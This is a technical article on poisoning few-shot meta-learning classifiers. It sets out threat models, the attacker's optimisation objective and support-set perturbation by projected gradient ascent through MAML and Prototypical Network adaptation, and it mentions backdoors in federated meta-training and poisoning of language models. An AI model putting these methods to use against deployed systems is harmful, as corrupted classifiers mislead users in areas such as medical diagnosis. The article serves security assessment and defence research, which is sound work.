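# Poisoning few-shot learning systems through the examples and tasks they learn from

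## How few-shot systems learn, and where their data can be tampered with

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a new classification problem from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary neural network retrained on so little data would overfit, meaning it would fit those examples but fail on others. The usual remedy is meta-learning. Developers train a single system, the meta-learner, on many small classification problems until it can turn a few examples of an unfamiliar problem into a usable classifier. This suits fields where labelled data are scarce or expensive, some of which are sensitive. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) mentions clinical risk assessment, glaucoma diagnosis and the identification of diseases in skin lesions.

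A few-shot system learns from so few examples that it depends heavily on each one. If someone slightly alters a few of them before the system learns from them, the resulting classifier may misclassify images from one category or from all of them, even when those images are unaltered. Security researchers call this data poisoning. What a poisoner can achieve depends on how the examples enter the system, so this section first explains how these systems learn.

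### One task, 25 images

Much of the research uses 5-way 5-shot tasks, in which a system receives five labelled photographs from each of five classes, such as cats, dogs, bicycles, teapots and pianos, and must then sort new photographs into those classes. The "way" is the number of classes, and the "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. The 25 labelled images are the support set, and the new photographs are the query set. Random guessing would score 20%. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses 15 query images per class, so each task is scored on 75 classifications, and averages the scores over 100 tasks.

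The photographs often come from miniImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes with 600 small colour images in each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses the now-standard split of 64 classes for training, 16 for checking progress and 20 for the final test. Because the test classes never appear in training, the system can't rely on remembering what they look like and must have learned how to learn from 25 images.

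A few-shot system learns how to adapt to new tasks during meta-training. The developers draw a practice task, or episode, from the training classes, with its own support set and query set. The system adapts to the support set, and the developers measure its errors on the query set. They then adjust the meta-learner's parameters so that adapting to the same support set would have produced fewer errors, and move on to the next task. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) describes this as two nested loops, an inner one that adapts to a task and an outer one that improves the adapting. Meta-training therefore uses entire tasks the way ordinary training uses single examples.

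Once meta-training is over, the meta-learner's parameters, written θ, stay fixed. A user with a new task supplies a support set S, and the meta-learner produces the parameters φ of a classifier for that task alone:

φ = f_θ(S)

The resulting classifier, called the adapted model, takes a query image x and returns a label, F(x; φ). In this notation, which is close to that of Xu and colleagues, meta-training is a search for the θ that minimizes the average loss on query images across many tasks. (The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse.) The support set is an input to a function, much as a photograph is an input to a classifier, so anyone who can change the support set can look for the change that most harms the output.

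### How the main families adapt

The function f_θ takes quite different forms in different systems, and an altered image does its damage by a different route in each.

The best-known optimisation-based method is MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the way of learning a new task and used meta-training to find a good place to start it from. Here θ is a set of initial network weights. To adapt, the system computes the loss on the 25 support images, works out which direction of change in the weights would reduce it, and takes a small step of size α in that direction:

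φ = θ − α∇L_S(θ)

MAML may repeat its fine-tuning step a few times. When Xu and colleagues tested it on unaltered 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, accuracy was 58.8% after one step, 62.6% after five and 63.1% after ten. They also tried the same fine-tuning from random weights, on tasks that MAML handled well. Accuracy was between 23.4% and 27.5%, compared with 63.3% to 66.5% from the learned starting point, θ, so most of the accuracy comes from θ. But the direction of each step comes only from the task's 25 training images, so an altered image can change the direction of every step that MAML takes.

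Prototypical Networks need no gradient steps at test time. A feature extractor, which is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, processes all 25 support images. For each class k the system averages the five vectors into one point, the prototype:

c_k = (1/5) × (sum of the feature vectors of the five images of class k)

A query image goes through the same extractor and receives the label of the nearest prototype. Snell and colleagues reported 68.2% accuracy with this method on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet. Because each prototype is the average of five feature vectors, an attacker who shifts the feature vector of one support image shifts the prototype of its class by only a fifth as much, and the other four prototypes do not move. In a 1-shot task, the prototype would shift by the full amount, because it is the feature vector of a single image.

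SNAIL is at the opposite extreme, with almost no built-in rule for comparing images. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) treats the task as a sequence. The network receives the 25 image-label pairs in random order, followed by an unlabeled 26th image, whose label it predicts. It alternates convolutions along the sequence, which gather information from earlier items, with attention, which picks out particular items. The weights don't change during adaptation, so the support set in effect serves as φ, as examples in the input do when today's language models learn a task from them. SNAIL's design doesn't confine an altered image's influence to its own class.

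Simple CNAPs combines a network that processes the whole support set with a fixed rule for classification. As Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, set it out, adaptation goes as follows:

1. A set encoder condenses the support images into a single description of the task, which does not depend on their order.
2. From this description, further small networks compute numbers that scale and shift the signals inside a pre-trained feature extractor, so that it emphasises the features useful for this task.
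3. The adjusted extractor turns the support images into vectors, and the system computes the mean of each class, as Prototypical Networks do.
4. The system estimates how widely the vectors of each class spread in each direction, and measures the distance from a query image to each class mean relative to that spread (the Mahalanobis distance).

Five images are far too few to estimate a class's spread in hundreds of dimensions, so Bateni and colleagues blend the estimate for the class with one for the whole task. In a 5-shot task, the class estimate gets a weight of 5/6 and the task estimate gets 1/6, with a small constant added for stability. A support image therefore influences the result through the extractor's settings, its class mean and the estimates of spread. By changing the extractor's settings, it can also move the vectors of images that nobody has tampered with, which cannot happen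 in a Prototypical Network.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an item that a trained classifier is about to classify. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data from which the classifier will learn. For few-shot learning, Oldewage and colleagues define evasion as perturbing an image in the query set and poisoning as perturbing images in the support set.

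Few-shot systems are extremely vulnerable to evasion. Goldblum and colleagues attacked the query images of 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, using systems trained without any defence. The accuracy of Prototypical Networks fell from 70.23% to 0.00%, and that of MetaOptNet, which fits a support vector machine to the extracted features, fell from 78.12% to 0.00%. However, an attacker using evasion must alter every image that the system is to misread. A poisoner alters the support set once, and the harm extends to query images that the poisoner never sees. This is harder to achieve, because the alteration has to work on photographs that may not exist yet.

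Both sorts of attack generally rely on the same procedure, projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly says projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker is climbing.) The attacker computes, for every pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss, and moves each pixel a small fixed step γ in the harmful direction. Any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to that limit; this is the projection. Then the attacker repeats the whole thing:

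x_new = Clip(x_old + γ · sign(∇L))

where Clip stands for the projection. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255 on miniImageNet, which means that no colour value may move by more than 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and they took 100 steps of 0.2 levels each. An observer comparing the two images would be unlikely to notice a difference.

Evasion and poisoning require different gradient computations. In evasion, the attacker backpropagates the loss through a fixed classifier to the query image. In poisoning, changing a support image changes φ and therefore the predictions, so the attacker must also differentiate through the adaptation f_θ(S). This is little more than differentiating an average for Prototypical Networks, but for MAML it requires backpropagating through every gradient step of the adaptation.

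### The two points of entry

An attacker can reach a few-shot system through the support set of a new task or through the material used in meta-training.

The support set is more exposed than the meta-training data. Meta-training happens once, under the developers' control, but someone has to collect a new support set for every new task. Oldewage and colleagues consider a trained meta-learner that runs as a service. An attacker who gets altered images into the 25 that a user submits corrupts that user's classifier without touching the service. The damage is confined to that task because θ is unchanged, so the next user with clean images gets a sound classifier. Most published attacks poison the support set.

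Poisoning the meta-training stage changes θ, so it can harm later tasks even when their support sets are entirely clean. Attackers have the most opportunity when many parties share the training. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, studied a federation, in which users keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. They found that one malicious update could plant a hidden rule, called a backdoor, which largely survived further training by honest participants. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, had earlier imagined a cruder attack, in which the attacker publishes whole datasets and trained models that look good and waits for a meta-learner to learn from them. They thought a good meta-learner would easily defeat attempts merely to slow its learning this way, and considered a backdoored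 model the more practical threat.

### Who attacked meta-learners first

That discussion was speculative because Rezaei and Liu, surveying the field in December 2019, had "not found any paper regarding meta-learning security". They also doubted that evasion applied to meta-learners, which they pictured as internal company tools that no outsider could query. Their survey missed the evasion results that Goldblum and colleagues had posted two months earlier, as well as *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018). They may have missed these partly because they treated few-shot learning as a separate methodology and left it out for lack of space.

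Attacks designed specifically to corrupt what a meta-learner learns date from 2020. Chen and colleagues posted one on federated meta-training in June. In September, Xu and colleagues posted an attack on the support set, which they tested on MAML, SNAIL and Prototypical Networks and called the first attacking algorithm against meta-learning. Their attack predates the work of Oldewage and colleagues, who incorrectly wrote two years later that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to carry out poisoning attacks on trained few-shot classifiers. Even the earlier version of that work, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, which Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner presented at a workshop, dates from 2021. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) had already described the attack by Xu and colleagues, while noting how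 little work there was on poisoned support sets.

Xu and colleagues' own claim is also too broad, and not only because of the federated attack. The June 2020 revision of the paper by Yin and colleagues includes an experiment in which MAML adapts to perturbed support images and is then tested on clean ones. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, accuracy fell from 61.45% to 41.49% when all the support images were perturbed, and to 56.74% when 40% of them were. Yin and colleagues made these images with a standard one-step evasion method because they wanted to train a more robust meta-learner. They did not search for the support set that would mislead the adaptation most, and Xu and colleagues appear to have been the first to publish such a search.

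The muddle has affected which attacks get compared. Oldewage and colleagues do not cite Xu and colleagues, and their baseline is ordinary evasion images moved into the support set. Their experiments therefore do not compare the two attacks that optimise a support set through the adaptation step.

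## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows about the system and can change. Without one, a report that poisoning cut a classifier's accuracy to 15% is hard to interpret, because the attacker could have rewritten the whole support set or added a single photograph to it. Xu and colleagues wrote their threat model for support sets as an optimisation problem, which is a convenient baseline for describing how other attacks differ.

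### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker replaces the clean support set S of a new task with an altered set S′, so the meta-learner produces parameters φ′ instead of φ. Xu and colleagues define the attack as a search for the most damaging S′:

maximise over S′: the average of L(F(x; φ′), y) over test examples (x, y) of the task, where φ′ = f_θ(S′)

subject to: at most k images in S′ differ from their originals in S, and no pixel of an altered image moves by more than ε

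Here L is the loss, and (k, ε) is the attacker's budget. An evasion attack on a single image needs only the limit ε. Xu and colleagues added k because a meta-learner takes in a set of images, and they reasoned that an attacker who alters fewer of them is less likely to be caught.

In the untargeted version, which Xu and colleagues also call a denial-of-service attack, the average covers test images of every class. In the targeted version, it covers only test images of one chosen class t. If t is "cat", the attacker wants the adapted model to misclassify unseen images of cats, and any wrong label will do. The objective doesn't cover the other four classes, so a targeted attack may harm them too. Xu and colleagues also distinguish a direct attack, in which the attacker alters support images of the target class, from an influence attack, in which the attacker alters images of another class,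 such as dogs, to make the model misclassify cats.

### Optimising without the test images

The attacker can't compute this objective directly, because it requires test images that the attacker doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore use the clean support set as a substitute:

maximise over S′: the sum of L(F(x; φ′), y) over the examples (x, y) in S, where φ′ = f_θ(S′)

The meta-learner learns from the altered set S′, and the attacker evaluates the result on the original set S. In a targeted 5-shot attack, the evaluation uses only the five clean images of class t.

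A Prototypical Network illustrates when this substitute should work. Suppose the attacker alters some cat images so that the cat prototype moves away from the region where the feature extractor puts cats. The clean cat images in S may then lie closer to the dog prototype, which raises the substitute loss. New cats will also be misclassified if the extractor puts them near the cats in S. The damage therefore carries over to the queries if the support images are typical of them and the attack has moved the boundary for the whole region. There is a real risk that the attack instead fits the particular images used to evaluate it, because each altered miniImageNet photograph gives the attacker 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers to adjust, and there are only 25 evaluation images.

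The substitute loss will probably also understate the damage. With k = 5, 20 of the 25 images used to compute it appear in S′, unaltered and correctly labelled. The adapted model has just learned from these images, so it is likely to classify them better than new ones. This doesn't bias the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report, which they measure on separate query images, but it may lead the attack to a weaker S′ than real test data would.

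*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* describes Xu and colleagues' attacker as getting no feedback from the classification of the query set. But someone who knows the whole model can compute the loss on any labelled image, so this attacker really lacks images, not feedback. Extra photographs may be harder to find for a rare skin disease than for cats.

Oldewage and colleagues assume that the attacker has a seed query set, which is a separate collection of labelled images from the same classes as the support set. The attacker maximises the loss on this set. They then measure the damage on up to 50 further query sets per task, none of which overlaps with the seed set. On tasks drawn from ImageNet, the attack cut accuracy from 52.2% to 1.5% on the seed queries and 14.8% on unseen ones. On flower classification tasks, it cut accuracy from 89.1% to 10.6% and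 27.7% respectively. Reporting only the seed accuracy would therefore have overstated the damage by 13 percentage points on the ImageNet tasks and 17 on the flower tasks. Oldewage and colleagues also excluded some datasets that were too small for a fair test on unseen queries, although the attack had cut seed accuracy on them to about zero.

Both of these attackers know the entire task. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who controls the images of a single class and doesn't know which other classes the victim will choose. At every step of the optimisation, the attacker draws a new set of other classes, new support images for them and new queries for all the classes. The altered images should then harm the classifier whichever other classes the victim chooses. This would suit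 an attacker who publishes a set of cat photographs and waits for someone to use them. However, the attacker needs a large stock of labelled images from other classes and has to supply every support image of the attacked class.

### Goal, knowledge and means

NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on availability, which disrupt a system's service to its users, from attacks on integrity, which make it produce predictions that serve the attacker. Untargeted poisoning belongs to the first kind. It is the natural test when sabotage is the worry, and it yields a single accuracy figure. But a user who notices that a classifier is usually wrong will stop using it. (Few-shot users may be slow to notice, since they have few labelled images to check it with.)

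An attack on integrity can be much harder to notice. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studies models that predict the label of one row of a table from other, labelled rows. The attacker wants one particular row to get the wrong label and every other prediction to stay the same, so that overall performance doesn't reveal the attack. Any assessment therefore needs to define "targeted", because the target is a whole class for Xu and colleagues and one row for Alparslan.

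An attack on a single known example can also be fragile. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-ran several attacks on ordinary image classifiers, changing one condition at a time. The feature collision attack succeeded in 92% of trials under its original conditions, but in only 7% when they flipped the target image left to right.

The assessor must also decide how much the attacker knows about the model. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, and NIST studies them mainly to test systems against the worst case and to evaluate defences. They are a poor estimate of the risk from an outsider. To estimate that risk, the assessor should compute the attack on a surrogate model and try it on the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that three attacks with success rates of 69% to 92% under their original conditions succeeded less than 20%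 of the time against networks of a different design. Xu and colleagues consider only the white-box case. Oldewage and colleagues also test attacks computed on surrogates, though in some of those experiments the attacker sees a limited number of the target's predictions.

What the attacker knows about the data is a separate assumption from what it knows about the model. Even when Oldewage and colleagues withhold the target model's internals, their attacker has the victim's clean support set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of data poisoning, describes a setting where attackers have limited knowledge of the dataset, or even of the exact task, as more realistic and still in need of work. Alparslan's attacker needs to know the target row's feature values but nothing about the model.

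A limit on the number of altered examples can apply to the whole support set or to each class. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) considers both, allowing T altered examples anywhere in the set or T in every class. In a 5-way task with T = 1, the attacker can alter five images under the per-class limit but only one under the whole-set limit. It also matters whether the attacker can choose which images to alter. Xu and colleagues let the attacker search all 25 images for the most damaging ones, so k = 1 in their results means one well-chosen image, whereas someone who contributes a single photograph has no such choice.

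The attacker must also use the same poisoned support set for every query. An analysis that looks for the worst poisoned set separately for each query therefore overstates the attacker's power. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the attacker share one budget across many test examples.

The limit on the size of the change is meant to keep the alteration from being noticed, which works only if the limit is small enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks described as leaving images natural-looking did not, and one made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. When they capped the change at 8/255 per pixel, every attack they tested became less effective. There is little reason to impose a limit if nobody will look at the images, and Wang and colleagues, who want guarantees against any attacker,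 allow arbitrary changes to both inputs and labels. Lai and colleagues also consider a limit on size, but theirs applies to the overall change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so their figures can't be compared with an ε for single pixels.

Whether the attacker may change labels depends on who does the labelling. If a user collects unlabelled photographs and labels them, the attacker can change only the pixels. The attacks by Xu, Oldewage, Tan and their colleagues all keep the correct labels. When examples arrive already labelled, the attacker may control both the examples and their labels. A limit on pixel changes then offers little protection, because the attacker can put a wrong label on a genuine example. Alparslan's attacker does almost this by adding copies of the target row to the table with the opposite label.

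The four attacks make these assumptions:

| Attack | Target | Knowledge of the model | Examples altered | Size of change | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Whole task or one class | Full | 1, 2, 5 or 10 of 25 in untargeted tests | 8/255 on photographs, 0.3 on handwritten characters | Kept |
| Tan and colleagues | One class | Full | All 5 images of one class, out of 25 | 12/255 in one of two methods | Kept |
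| Oldewage and colleagues, white-box test | Whole task | Full | 20% of the images in every class, in sets of up to 500 | 0.05 | Kept |
| Alparslan | One row | None | 1 to 5 rows, in tables of at most 2,400 | Whole row replaced | Wrong label |

### Budgets that look alike

The ε values in this table are harder to compare than they seem because the papers scale pixels differently. Xu and colleagues measure pixels from 0 to 1, so their limit of 8 levels out of 255 is about 3% of the range. Oldewage and colleagues rescale their images to run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide. They explain that ε = 0.1 allows a change of "±10% or an absolute change of ±0.2", which makes ε a share of the full range, as it is for Xu and colleagues. On that reading, their ε of 0.05 allows about 13 levels, more than one and a half times Xu and colleagues' limit. But their pseudocode clips the change at ε itself,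 so running it on images scaled from −1 to 1 would allow ±0.05, which is about 6 levels and less than Xu and colleagues allow. Which attacker has more freedom therefore depends on whether Oldewage and colleagues' code scales ε to the wider range.

The same ambiguity affects the surrogate tests by Oldewage and colleagues, most of which use ε = 0.3. This is about 77 levels under their stated convention, or about 38 under the pseudocode. They call changes of this size mostly imperceptible, but either would be easy to notice in a photograph. Xu and colleagues also use 0.3, but only on Omniglot, a collection of simple handwritten characters.

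"Twenty percent of the support set" is also ambiguous. For Xu and colleagues with k = 5, it means the five images the attacker found most damaging. For Tan and colleagues it means all five images of one class, and for Oldewage and colleagues a fifth of the images in each class. Suppose the victim is a Prototypical Network on a 5-way 5-shot task, and an alteration of size ε can shift an image's feature vector by a distance d. Tan and colleagues' attacker can move one prototype by d and leaves the other four unchanged. An attacker who alters one image per class can move all five prototypes, but each by only d/5. Although both alter five images by the same amount, the first is far more likely to make the system misread one class completely.

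The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of images. Twenty percent of 25 images is five, while 20% of 500 is 100. Five planted images would make up only 1% of the larger set. The proportion determines how far a prototype moves, but the attacker's effort and risk of discovery grow with the number of images planted.

Research on larger training sets also suggests that the percentage of data poisoned is not enough to describe an attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while varying the dataset's size, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed was nearly the same regardless of dataset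 size. Neither result concerns few-shot learning, but an assessment should still give the number of altered examples, the size of the support set and the number altered in each class.

Researchers also measure damage in different ways. Xu and colleagues report accuracy, and only on miniImageNet tasks where the clean system scored over 55%. Oldewage and colleagues mainly report the relative drop, which is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. The benchmark they use varies the number of classes, and this affects the relative drop. Two classifiers that fall from 60% to chance level are equally useless, but the relative drop is 67% in a 5-way task, where chance is 20%, and 92% in a 20-way task, where chance is 5%.

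### Whether an outsider can reach the support set

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind published attacks. They concluded that poisoning researchers assume the attacker can alter an impractically large share of the training data. Their example is a hypothetical company that exposes 1% of its data, less than most academic attacks require.

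This criticism applies differently to few-shot learning. One image out of 25 is already 4%, so an attacker who controls any of the images controls at least that share. The important question is how likely the attacker's images are to end up among the 25. Wang and colleagues describe a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet. Suppose that 1% of the available images are poisoned and the user picks 25 at random. The chance of picking at least one poisoned image is about 22%, but the chance is under 3% for two or more and less than one in 100,000 for five or more. For an attacker who scatters images across the web, results for k = 1 are therefore much more relevant than results for k = 5 or k = 10. An attacker who concentrates on one class, for example by publishing a convenient album of cats, could do far better, and Tan and colleagues' threat model suits that case. Neither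 attacker would normally be able to see the rest of the support set, although Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can.

Access is more plausible when a system learns from a database that many people use. Alparslan points out that some data platforms let users run tabular models directly on the table where the data are stored, so anyone who can write to the table can affect the next prediction. Alparslan's attacker must be able to overwrite rows, and those rows must reach the model before it makes the prediction. The attacker must also control the labels, which rules out many people who can add data. For example, a loan applicant creates a row by filling in a form, but the label, such as whether the borrower repaid, usually comes from the lender.

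A small support set from a trusted source is the hardest to poison, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to do it. If a dermatologist photographs and labels 25 skin lesions, an outsider cannot contribute to the set. Only an insider or an intruder who can write to the files remains a threat. This person might see all 25 images and choose which to alter, as Xu and colleagues assume, but could also swap the labels or replace the photographs. Slight changes to a few images make sense only if the dermatologist is likely to look at the files again before the system learns from them.

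## Computing the most damaging support set

With k = 5 on miniImageNet, an attacker looking for the worst possible S′ has to set 105,840 colour values across five photographs, and can move each value up or down by as much as ε. Xu and colleagues search this space with projected gradient ascent, which is also used to produce evasion images, but they rerun the meta-learner's adaptation in every round. The search may find a support set that is only locally the worst, so the damage it achieves is a lower bound on the damage possible.

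### One round of the attack

Suppose the attacker has already decided which k images to alter. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Combine the k altered images with the untouched ones to form the current S′, keeping all the correct labels.
2. Run the meta-learner on S′ to obtain the adapted parameters, φ′ = f_θ(S′).
3. Classify the clean support images with the adapted model and compute the loss.
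4. Compute the derivative of this loss with respect to every pixel of the altered images.
5. Move each pixel by γ in the direction that raises the loss, clip the total change at ε, and start again.

(The published pseudocode has an intersection sign where it needs a set difference. The altered images should replace their originals and join the support images that the attacker has left alone.)

After every round, the attacker discards the classifier and adapts a new one, unlike in an evasion attack. Repeated adaptation is practical only because few-shot adaptation is so quick.

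On miniImageNet, Xu and colleagues take 100 steps of 0.2 levels each, so a pixel can move 20 levels in total, though its net change is limited to 8. It can reach that limit in 40 steps, and the remaining steps let it reverse if the best direction changes as other pixels change. Oldewage and colleagues similarly tie the step size to the limit ε, using γ = rε/L for L steps. The values in their white-box test imply r = 3, so a pixel can move 3ε in total.

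Other optimisers fit into the same loop. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* also tries the Carlini and Wagner method, which has no fixed ε and minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays high until the model misclassifies. This suits an assessor who wants to know how small a damaging change can be, rather than how much damage a change of a given size can do.

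### The gradient through MAML

Step 4 is the difficult one. Let x′ be an altered support image and (x, y) a clean image used to measure the damage. The prediction F(x; φ′) doesn't contain x′ anywhere, so x′ can affect the loss only by changing φ′. The chain rule splits this effect into two factors:

∂L/∂x′ = (∂φ′/∂x′) · (∂L/∂φ′)

The factor ∂L/∂φ′ measures how the loss changes with the adapted parameters, and ordinary backpropagation computes it. The factor ∂φ′/∂x′ measures how the adapted parameters change with the altered image, and its form depends on the meta-learner.

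For MAML with a single inner step, φ′ = θ − α∇L_S′(θ). The starting point θ and the step size α don't depend on the support set, which leaves

∂φ′/∂x′ = −α · ∂/∂x′ [∇L_S′(θ)]

The expression in brackets is already a derivative with respect to the weights. The attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the image, and so needs second derivatives.

A model with one weight is enough to illustrate the whole calculation. Let the prediction be f(x) = θx with θ = 0, the loss ½(θx − y)² and the inner step α = 0.5. The support set and the query are both the single point (1, 1). The derivative of the support loss with respect to θ is (θx − y)x, which is −x when θ = 0 and y = 1, so one inner step gives φ = 0.5x. The clean support point has x = 1, so φ = 0.5 and the query loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

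The derivative of the query loss with respect to φ is φ − 1 = −0.5, and the derivative of φ with respect to the support input is 0.5, so the derivative of the query loss with respect to the support input is −0.25. Because this is negative, the attacker raises the loss by making the support input smaller. If ε is 0.2 and each step is 0.05, the input reaches 0.8 after four rounds and clipping keeps it there. Then φ = 0.4 and the query loss is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18, an increase of 44%.

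The poisoned point (0.8, 1) lies on a steeper line than the clean one, so a learner that fitted it perfectly would end up with φ = 1.25, which is too high. MAML ends up with a φ that is too low, because it takes only one gradient step and the smaller input makes the gradient smaller. The attack exploits how the system learns at least as much as what the data imply, so the attacker has to differentiate through the adaptation procedure the victim uses.

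With several inner steps, the altered image affects every step directly, and it also affects each later step through the weights it has already changed. Write φ_j for the weights after j steps:

∂φ_(j+1)/∂x′ = (I − αH_j) · ∂φ_j/∂x′ − αM_j

Here I is the identity matrix, H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss with respect to the weights (the Hessian), and M_j holds the mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the image. In the one-weight example, 1 − αH = 0.5, so a second inner step halves the effect carried over from the first. The second step's direct effect happens to be zero, so ∂φ/∂x′ drops from 0.5 to 0.25. With two steps, moving the support input to 0.8 lowers φ from 0.75 to 0.672 and raises the query loss from 0.031 to 0.054.

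Nobody builds these matrices for a real network, since H_j would have a trillion entries for a network of a million weights. The attacker works backwards from the loss and needs only the product of H_j with a vector at each step. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues note in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) that computing such a product takes the same amount of computation as a gradient, to within a constant factor. Memory is the tighter constraint, because the computer must store every inner step until the backward pass reaches it. When they meta-trained a small network on 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, about 16 inner steps filled a 12 GB graphics card. An attacker's gradient runs back through the same steps, so its memory use should grow similarly. The one to ten steps that Xu and colleagues tested are manageable.

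A popular shortcut reduces this computation in MAML, but an attacker can't simply use it. Finn and colleagues dropped the second derivatives from meta-training and found that accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet barely changed (63.15% without them and 63.11% with them), while network computation was about a third faster. The shortcut works because φ contains θ itself, so dropping the second derivatives still leaves a useful gradient with respect to θ. The support image x′, however, enters φ only through the inner gradient. If the attacker treats that gradient as a constant, φ no longer depends on x′, and the computed derivative with respect to x′ is zero.

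An attacker could keep the mixed derivatives M_j and drop only the Hessians H_j. In the two-step example, this gives a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The attack uses only the sign, which is still correct, so the shortcut would not change the attack in that example. In a network with many weights, it could also get some signs wrong, so it would need testing.

Rajeswaran and colleagues avoid storing the steps in another way. Their learner adapts until it reaches a minimum of the support loss plus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from θ. The derivative of the adapted weights with respect to θ then depends on the final weights but not on the path to them. By the same argument, an attacker can compute ∂φ′/∂x′ = −(H + λI)⁻¹M at the final weights. But ordinary MAML stops after a few steps, well before it reaches a minimum, so the formula would be only an approximation there.

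MAML may also be unusually vulnerable. Finn and colleagues describe meta-training as making the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the parameters, so that small changes to the weights can greatly reduce it. The same sensitivity could help an attacker greatly increase the loss with small changes.

### Why few-shot learning makes the exact gradient affordable

Attacks of this sort began outside meta-learning. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats poisoning in general as a two-level optimisation problem, with the learner's problem nested inside the attacker's. Back-gradient optimisation (2017) was an early method for differentiating through training.

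For ordinary deep networks, the exact calculation is infeasible because the attacker would have to backpropagate through the entire training run, as *Witches' Brew* (2020) explains. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the gradient by backpropagating through only two training steps. It does this for 24 networks at different stages of training, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's initial random weights or the order in which it will see the data. This takes 5,760 forward and backward passes for each poison.

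A white-box attack on MAML avoids both problems. The attacker knows the starting point θ, which is the same for every task, and "training" consists of a few gradient steps on 25 images. A 100-round attack on a five-step MAML differentiates through only 500 inner steps in total.

### Prototypical Networks and SNAIL

Prototypical Networks and SNAIL need no second derivatives, because they don't compute gradients when they adapt. For a Prototypical Network with feature extractor h and a 5-shot task,

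∂c_k/∂x′ = (1/5) · ∂h(x′)/∂x′

This is one fifth of an ordinary derivative of the extractor, and one backward pass computes it. The extractor's weights don't depend on the support set, so the attacker can compute the clean images' feature vectors once and reuse them in every round.

The other factor, ∂L/∂c_k, gives the direction in which the attack pushes each prototype. Snell and colleagues turn the distances from a query to the prototypes into class probabilities, and the images the classifier is least sure of influence this direction most.

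SNAIL reads the support set and the query as one sequence, so a standard backward pass can compute the gradient of its prediction with respect to a support image just as it would for the query. But SNAIL predicts the label of only one query at a time, so measuring the loss on 25 clean images takes 25 sequences, which the attacker can process together as a batch.

### Pushing a classifier below chance

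A two-class Prototypical Network with one-dimensional features shows how a single altered example can ruin a task. Class A has support features 0, 1 and 2, so its prototype is 1. Class B has 5, 6 and 7, so its prototype is 6. The six original points also serve as queries, and each is closest to the correct prototype, so accuracy is 100%.

Suppose the attacker changes the feature of A's third example from 2 to 20. A's prototype moves to (0 + 1 + 20)/3 = 7, past B's prototype at 6. The queries at 0, 1 and 2 are now closer to B's prototype, so the classifier gets all three wrong. It also mislabels the query at 7 as A. Only the queries at 5 and 6 are still classified correctly, so accuracy is 2 out of 6, or 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

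A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. To score lower, it must have learned something false. Here the altered example has moved A's prototype to the far side of B's, so the classifier consistently assigns A's real examples to B. In practice, the white-box attack by Oldewage and colleagues also made a few-shot classifier's predictions worse than chance.

Moving the third example by other amounts gives a less obvious result. The losses below are averages over the six queries, using squared distances:

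| Third example of A | Prototype of A | Correct queries | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean) | 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 7 | 2 of 6 | 5.78 |
| 26 | 9 | 3 of 6 | 19.51 |

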